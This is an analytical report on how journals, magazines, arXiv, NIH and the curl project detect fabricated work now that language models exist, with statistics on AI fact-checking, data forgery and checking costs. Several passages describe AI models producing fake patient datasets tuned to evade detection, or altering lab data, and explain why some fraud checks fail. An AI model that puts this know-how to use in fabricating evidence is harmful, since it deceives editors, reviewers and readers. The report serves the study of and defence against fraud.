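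That last result is weak evidence about how models handle new claims, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the right article was among those supplied at least 96% of the time. The models mostly had to recognise that someone had already checked the claim. This is useful for recurring rumours, but a quotation invented for one magazine has no earlier fact-check.

Automated fact-checking systems do worse when they have to find the evidence themselves than when people find it for them. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that earlier systems classified 54 to 73% of real-world claims correctly with evidence they had found, and more than 81% with evidence people had chosen. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap of 14 to 22 percentage points across four collections of claims.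 Systems also did not carry over well between subjects. The best system on biomedical claims scored 0.70 there, but only 0.31 on social media posts about the climate.

Chen and colleagues turned the published guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions that a model could consult as it worked. The instructions cover tasks such as verifying quotations and comparing independent sources. Accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points, mostly because the models searched better, and the best system reached 76.9%.

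Many of those tests used models from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search in February 2026, on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reports. Four scored above 90%, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.6%. Scores fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model, when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. More than 70% of the errors arose because a chatbot found the wrong source or none. When it found the right one, it almost always read it correctly. Newer models have replaced these six and probably no longer make some of these errors.

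Chatbots that scored 88 to 96% on sound questions scored between 19 and 70% when the researchers slightly altered a fact in the question. The highest rate of accepting the false premise was 64%. An editor with Margaux Blanchard's pitch would therefore be safer asking a chatbot whether there is any evidence that Gravemont exists than asking when forensic teams began training there.

A link in a model's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and was right 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one less often and was right more often. Models also misreport sources they have been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, in which models summarised a document. Among the latest models of four leading American developers, the lowest hallucination rate was 6.5% and the highest 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released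 in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so this kind of error does not necessarily disappear as models improve.

Overall accuracy can also hide errors on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), six models checked 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

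Human experts working alone are not a reliable benchmark either. In *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026), PhD-level specialists judged claims from AI research reports and were right only 60.8% of the time on a hidden set with known answers. The researchers then let a program challenge existing labels if it submitted evidence, and an auditor settled each dispute. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden set was 90.9%. People seem to be much better at ruling on a specific objection than at checking a long list from scratch.

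### When people rely on the answer

DeVerna and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment that inaccurate or poorly justified AI fact-checks can impair people's ability to judge headlines. Explanations do not reliably fix this. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which explaining a system's verdicts made people more inclined to follow it when it was wrong, and another in which written explanations helped members of the public, but not journalists, spot false information.

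In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one of the available fact-checking tools while consulting a chatbot, but some still relied on the chatbot too much. Some verified an answer by asking the same chatbot again. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. An editor who uses AI to check a pitch should at least open the source it cites, as one journalist in Warren's study said she would.

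### Checking one feature

Suppose a magazine receives a 1,500-word feature with 30 checkable facts, six quoted people and a scene that only the writer describes, such as a night shift on a hospital ward. Twelve of the facts are names, dates and places. Another 12 are about the contents of a study, a law or an official document. The other six rest on private papers, such as a patient's bill. The table gives rough estimates of the time a checker would need, with and without AI.

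| What needs checking | Check that can settle it | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 names, dates and places | Record check | 60 | 12 |
| 12 statements about public documents | Record check, including reading the passage | 144 | 60 |
| 6 facts from private papers | Evidence check | 90 | 60 |
| 6 people's quotations | Evidence check against recordings | 90 | 30 |
| Whether the 6 people spoke to the writer | Contact check | 180 | 180 |
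| The scene on the ward | Evidence check, and a call to someone else who was there | 75 | 75 |
| Total | | 639 | 417 |

The total without AI is a little under 11 hours, in line with what magazines told Borel and colleagues. The nature magazine bioGraphic suggested 8 to 12 hours for a story, and Discover Magazine's target of 25 hours for 3,100 words would come to about 12 hours at this length. At $27.76 an hour, the average rate publications reported in 2018, the check would cost about $300 without AI and $190 with it.

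The 24 facts in public records account for most of the time AI saves. It can search for all of them at once and show the checker the relevant passages, which the checker still has to read. Even if it were as accurate as the best chatbot on the BBC questions, it would get about one of the 24 wrong. It can also transcribe the recordings and find each quotation, so the checker only has to listen to a few seconds of audio for each. In the private papers, it can find the right line but cannot tell whether the patient's bill is genuine.

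The calls take as long with AI as without it, and the checker should get each phone number from a hospital switchboard or a university's staff list. Software can check the scene against the weather and the ward's visiting hours, and a mismatch would be revealing, but it cannot establish that the writer was there. For that, the checker needs a nurse who remembers the visit or photographs the writer took that night. Together, the calls and the scene make up 40% of the work without AI and 61% with it.

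A magazine that cannot afford seven hours has to choose, and the best choice depends on what it fears. Most mistakes by an honest writer would probably be among the 24 facts in public records, where AI makes checking cheap. A forger can look those up too. If *k* of the six people never spoke to the writer, and the checker reaches *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one invented interview is

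1 − C(6 − *k*, *n*) / C(6, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. Two calls take about an hour. They are certain to expose a writer who invented five or six of the interviews, and have an 80% chance of exposing one who invented three. If the writer invented only one, the chance is 33%, and the checker would have to call all six to be sure.

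## What happened when institutions changed their checks

Fully checking one article takes hours, and most gatekeepers still use the routines they had before language models. Some have changed them, and a few have figures from before and after the change. The most informative figures come from a medical journal that began asking for the data behind its papers several years before ChatGPT.

### Patient records at a medical journal

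Published reports of randomised trials usually give only averages for each treatment group. At first, the editors of *Anaesthesia* asked for the spreadsheet of each patient's data only when a trial looked suspicious. From March 2019 they requested it for every trial from seven countries that sent the journal many papers, including China, Egypt, India and Japan, and for trials from other countries once they had provisionally accepted them.

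*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers the 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, a hospital doctor and one of the journal's editors, checked them himself.

| | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Editors had patient records | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
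| Carlisle found false data | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
| Carlisle judged the trial fatally flawed | 8 (3%) | 35 (17%) |

Over the whole period, he found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with patient records (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without them (2%). "False" included copied rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, so some of it may have been honest error. He judged 40 of the 153 trials with records (26%) fatally flawed, compared with 1% of those without.

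The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of the records, because the editors sometimes asked for them when they already had doubts. Comparing the two periods avoids most of this problem, since it counts every trial submitted. If the papers were no worse after March 2019 than before, the old routine caught only about 13% of the false data the new one would have found. Carlisle's statistical analysis supports this reading, because the date of submission made no clear difference once he allowed for whether he had the records.

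The records helped because they contain far more numbers than a paper does. The typical paper described patients at the start of the trial with five measurements, while the typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value, sorted the rows in different ways and looked for repeated sequences. He had edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal had published it. When he sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found copied blocks. A test for improbable averages would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

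Nothing else about the papers identified fatally flawed trials as well as patient records did. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 trials from the later period. The editors had patient records for all 35 that they had judged fatally flawed. These trials tended to have fewer authors, and each took place at a single centre, but the same was true of many sound trials. They were registered in advance as often as the others. A standard risk-of-bias tool gave its worst rating to 34% of the fatally flawed trials and 44% of those with milder problems, so it would have pointed editors towards the wrong papers.

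These verdicts rest largely on the judgement of Carlisle, who knew where each paper came from. Among trials with records, he found false data in 9 of 10 from Egypt, 27 of 56 from China and 2 of 11 from Japan. He asks in the paper whether he found more in some countries because he expected to. Whatever the true rates, honest researchers in Egypt faced a check that researchers in France usually did not.

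The journal later removed this unfairness by requesting patient records for every trial that went to peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months of these requests. Of 68 groups, 59 sent their records. Six groups reported mistakes in their own papers after receiving the request but before anyone had looked at the data, and one group withdrew its paper. Another group refused because of ethical concerns, so the rule may exclude honest researchers whose patients never agreed to share their records.

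Requesting data takes one email, but checking it takes much more work. Carlisle spent over 24 hours on one spreadsheet and sometimes found false data only on a second or third look. The journal was receiving a trial about every two days. If each took three hours to check, the work would fill about a third of a full-time job. Carlisle suggests that journals employ a part-time analyst.

Better checks at one journal also shift some fake papers to others. By the time Carlisle wrote, 24 of the trials with false data had been published, 21 of them in other journals. Confidentiality rules had kept *Anaesthesia* from warning other editors until a paper came out.

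### Patient records written by a model

These trials predate ChatGPT. Inventing thousands of numbers by hand is tedious, which is presumably why so many forgers copied blocks of rows and altered a few values. A language model can write a program that produces as many new rows as the forger wants.

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three imaginary eye studies. In 304 tests they found 103 signs of fabrication, including names that did not match the patient's gender, first visits at weekends and ages that disagreed with birth dates. They then customised the model with instructions to avoid such flaws and had it produce 12 more datasets. The signs fell to 14, and four datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had something odd, but GPT-4o is a 2024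 model, and any journal that publishes its tests gives forgers the same list of flaws to avoid.

Older statistical checks fare no better. One tests whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.48 is wrong. A forger who invents the individual ratings and lets a program average them will always pass this check. *Anaesthesia*'s editors caught people who had made up the records badly. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a detector for invented results tables, notes that the arithmetic checks were not designed for papers written entirely by a model.

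A model can also match averages that a forger gives it. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three models summary statistics on 12 variables for 1,000 real patients with hip fractures, and each model wrote 1,000 invented records. The averages in one set differed from the real ones by 0.027 standard deviations on average, and in another by 0.164. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) explains that matching statistics prove little about where a dataset came from, because a vast number of possible datasets share the same statistics and only a tiny fraction of them could have come from real measurement. An expert can therefore look for relationships in the data that could not occur in nature, but has to know which ones to look for.

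Some models are less willing than others to help with research fraud. *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced content that someone could use for fraud about 1% of the time, and xAI's Grok-3 did so more than 30% of the time. A forger can choose the more helpful model. Developers cannot simply block every request for synthetic data, because researchers also have honest uses for it, such as protecting patients' privacy.

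Small sets of laboratory data can be fabricated too. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) asked ChatGPT's data analysis tool for measurements from a qubit, the basic component of a quantum computer, and got four graphs that could all have come from one device. They then gave it real measurements that showed nothing special and had it add a peak, in a strip only a few pixels wide, that physicists would read as a sign of a major discovery. They also uploaded recordings of background noise from a common laboratory instrument, and the tool produced new noise with the same mix of frequencies.

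The tool failed when Frolov and Kravchenko wanted a whole archive. A real study of this kind can take months and leave thousands of files, with timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings that have to agree with each other. The version they tested, based on ChatGPT 5.4, lost track of its own changes and could not reliably return to an earlier version of the data. They therefore recommend that scientists share far more of their original files. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, and an AI agent that keeps its work in files and writes one program to generate the whole archive would probably have less trouble. Sharing original files may therefore not protect against fabrication for long.

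An evidence check still makes forgery harder, but less so than in 2019, because a forger can now fabricate a single requested spreadsheet in about an hour. Editors can ask for instrument files in the maker's own format, which are harder to imitate, or contact the hospital, though contacting it settles nothing if nobody answers. *Anaesthesia* tried something similar and spent what Carlisle calls "many frustrating fruitless hours" trying to reach ethics committees and regulators abroad.

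In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (2026), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues that a long reference list no longer shows that an author has read widely, because anyone can generate one. He proposes that conferences ask for fewer references and, as evidence for them, an archived record of an AI-assisted literature search, with its queries and results. A reader could then check that the works exist and see how the author found them, but not whether the author had read them.

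### Faces, bank accounts and oral examinations

Newsrooms have mostly turned to identity checks and live checks. They have only individual cases as evidence, so they can't tell how many impostors get through. Payment details exposed Margaux Blanchard and the invented columnist in Mississippi, but *Science* paid the false Caroline Williams without noticing anything wrong.

A determined impostor can pass an identity check with somebody else's papers. In 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs under stolen identities. According to the US Justice Department, the workers were employed by more than 300 American companies. Those employers would have needed a name, documents and somewhere to send the wages, all of which the scheme provided.

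Video calls can be faked too. Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video conference with deepfakes of colleagues, which are software imitations of their faces and voices. Few people would go to that trouble to sell a $1,000 article, but the software keeps getting cheaper. The impostor who applied to Andrew Losowsky's newsroom apparently used his own face, since nobody on the call knew what the real candidate looked like. A video call is a much better check if the gatekeeper can compare the face with an independent picture or, as Losowsky did, show it to someone who has met the person.

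Established writers pass all these checks, including those who have a model do their writing. Tom Zeller writes in Columbia Journalism Review that Undark now also receives unwanted AI text from journalists, authors and academics with recognisable names.

An oral examination requires people to explain their submitted work in person. The 33 invented students in the University of Reading's test could not have attended one. A real student who had pasted in a model's answers would at least have had to learn them, and a university mainly wants to know whether students understand the subject. But oral examinations take time. The five modules in that test received 1,134 genuine submissions, and a 15-minute conversation about each would take an examiner about 280 hours. Examining a random tenth of them would take about 28 hours.

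Oral examinations disadvantage some honest people, such as those who have a stammer, have severe anxiety or speak the language poorly, and a university would need to assess them another way. Oral examinations also work badly online, where a student can read a chatbot's answers from the screen. A university can usually examine its students in person, but a magazine cannot do that with a freelancer on another continent.

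Live checks are also much less useful against people who invented the material themselves. Stephen Glass and Claas Relotius knew their stories thoroughly and answered their editors' questions for years. A conversation exposes someone who has not thought about the text, like the young woman who called Undark, but a fabricator who has memorised an invented interview can talk about it as fluently as an honest reporter. An editor who suspects fabrication has to call the person quoted.

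### Vouching and peer review at arXiv

Moderators at the preprint archive arXiv look at submissions briefly. The archive used to accept a first paper from anyone with an email address at a recognised university or research institute. Since 21 January 2026, a newcomer has also needed the endorsement of an established arXiv author in the same field. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that arXiv made the change to reduce a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

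A forger now has to find a real scientist who will vouch for them, or use the account of someone who has already posted. Either is much harder than getting an email address, and the rule adds almost no work for arXiv because the endorsers do it. But one endorsement lets a person keep posting in that section. The rule is hardest on honest newcomers who know nobody in the field, such as researchers without a university post or in small departments far from the main centres.

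In October 2025, arXiv had already announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles and opinion pieces only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv called this stricter enforcement of existing rules. In a press release that 404 Media quotes, it said that language models had made papers, especially those without new results, "fast and easy to write". This rule also leaves the checking to others, so it protects arXiv only as well as journals and conferences check. By Yin's estimate, journals let through most of the hallucinated references in biology preprints. Honest authors also have to wait for the review, which often takes months.

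Since July 2026, authors have also risked a year's suspension from arXiv if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as non-existent references or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. That standard protects authors from the errors of AI-text detectors. It also limits the rule to careless authors, since anyone who looks up the references and deletes the notes can avoid suspension.

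arXiv introduced all three rules within nine months while models were improving quickly, so it would be hard to credit any later fall in fabricated papers to one of them.

### A cap on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since 25 September 2025, under the policy set out in its *Apply Responsibly* (2025). The agency also refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed". According to Ohio State University, renewals and revised applications count towards the six, but training and conference grants do not. Almeida (2026), citing the agency's notice, reports that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round.

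Such cases were rare, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If 1,000 researchers applied, with 13 of them sending ten applications each and the others sending two, the cap would remove 52 of 2,104 applications, or about 2.5%. The cap is probably most useful for preventing a future flood of applications, because a researcher with a good model could now draft one every day.

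Measuring the limit's effect will take some care, because totals of applications submitted in each calendar year would mix two years' allowances. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) notes that the limit counts applications by review date, so those for the 25 May 2026 deadline already count towards 2027.

A cap works only if one person cannot easily apply under several names. NIH applicants apply through an employer, which makes it hard to invent a researcher. A magazine that allowed each freelancer six pitches a year would hardly slow down somebody like the writer or writers behind the 13 bylines at Business Insider. NIH can enforce the cap easily, but the cap does not test whether the six applications are truthful. It can also discourage honest collaboration, because someone who has led six applications cannot jointly lead a seventh. The ban on AI-written applications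 is harder to enforce, since reviewers see only the text and would have to judge whether AI wrote it by reading it.

### No more payment for reports of flaws

The software project curl stopped paying people who report security flaws in it. curl is a free tool that other programs use to transfer data, and it has perhaps 30 billion installations. The project had paid for reports since April 2019, from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one, but a language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist.

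Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, counted 477 reports in *curl bug-bounty stats*, about six a month. The team confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as security flaws. By 2025 only about 5% of reports were genuine, and each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, according to an account of Stenberg's posts on the website CoClaw. If each report takes three people an hour, the team needed about 20 person-hours to find one real flaw at the old rate and 60 at the new one.

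The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In its new policy, quoted by TechRadar, it blamed the payments for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". At the same time, it moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that reports had fallen, though it was too early to be sure why, and that some machine-made junk had already reached the new inbox. As he explained in *curl security moves again* (2026), the team soon decided that leaving HackerOne had been a mistake. It went back in March without restoring the payments.

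After that the junk almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that nearly every report now used AI and that bad ones were no longer a problem. But by his email of 11 April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. That week the team received seven and confirmed one as a security flaw, about the same share as in the early years. Many of the others described real bugs that were not security risks, or unclear documentation. A week later Stenberg described a "high volume high quality flood".

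Ending payments did not reduce curl's workload for long. It may have driven away people who invented flaws for money, but in the same months models also became much better at finding real flaws, and the team had changed platforms twice. The timing suggests that better models were the main reason for the improvement, since junk was still arriving two weeks after payments ended. Without payments, a forger has little to gain except attention. But honest researchers also lost a source of income, as curl had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

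curl had an advantage over magazines and journals because its team can test a report against the program itself. When a report is easy to test, it matters little that a machine wrote it, and the team can welcome as many good ones as it has time for. An editor cannot rerun an interview.

### Fees and deposits

A fee for each attempt makes forgery less profitable. Suppose a forger has a 1% chance of selling a pitch for $1,000. Each pitch is worth $10 on average, so a $20 fee would make the forger lose money. An honest writer with a 10% chance would still make money, but the fee would take a fifth of their expected income. If the forger's pitches sold as often as the honest writer's, the fee would deter neither, so it works only alongside a check that already rejects most fakes.

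A deposit is fairer to honest writers, because the magazine could return it once it has reached one of the people named in the pitch. Forgers would lose $20 with each pitch. The magazine would have to make the calls and handle many small payments. Even a refundable $20 is a lot of money for some writers, and others have no bank card that works abroad.

Authors owe a submission fee whatever the editor decides, but they owe a publication fee only if the paper is accepted, which gives the journal a financial reason to accept it. Some of the journals that accepted John Bohannon's fake cancer paper charged publication fees.

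### Audits without warning

An institution can also check a few texts thoroughly and keep secret which ones. In ACFE's survey of employee fraud, organisations that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 per fraud, and the typical fraud lasted 8 months. At the other organisations, the figures were $149,000 and 16 months.

These figures show only a correlation. All 18 precautions in the survey were associated with lower losses. Organisations with a written code of conduct had losses 50% lower, the same difference as for surprise audits, but a document can hardly halve losses by itself. Organisations with a code of conduct probably take fraud seriously in other ways too, and the same may be true of those with surprise audits. Frauds in banking also had a median duration of 8 months, and banks have many other controls.

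Organisation size explains less. Only 16% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones, but small organisations lost only slightly more per fraud than the largest ones.

The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody found. If surprise audits uncover many small thefts that would otherwise stay hidden, the median loss falls even when no large theft ends sooner. An organisation could test the effect by choosing half its departments at random for surprise audits and comparing losses between the two groups after a few years.

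There is still a good argument for checking a few texts deeply. Suppose an editor has ten hours a month to check 100 articles. Six minutes on each is enough to search for a few names and references, but a forger who knows this will use real ones, and the check will then catch almost nothing. Spending an hour on each of ten articles chosen at random would give the editor time to call the people quoted. If this deeper check exposes nine in ten of the fakes it examines, each fake has a 9% chance of exposure, and a writer who publishes 20 of them has an 85% chance of being caught at least once.

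Whether a 9% risk deters anyone depends on what they would lose. If a fake brings in $1,000, it is worth trying unless exposure would cost the writer more than about $10,000. A staff reporter would lose much more than that, and Glass also lost the chance of a career in law. Someone posing as an invented freelancer loses only the false name. Institutions can therefore use random checks for writers whose identity they know, but they need to do a contact check on every stranger's first article.

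Light checks are still worth making on every text, because software can look up references for a few cents and careless authors will not have prepared for it. Deeper checks should go to writers chosen by random draw. Honest writers who are chosen lose an hour or two finding their notes and recordings, but the draw ignores their country and reputation, unlike the list of seven countries at *Anaesthesia*.
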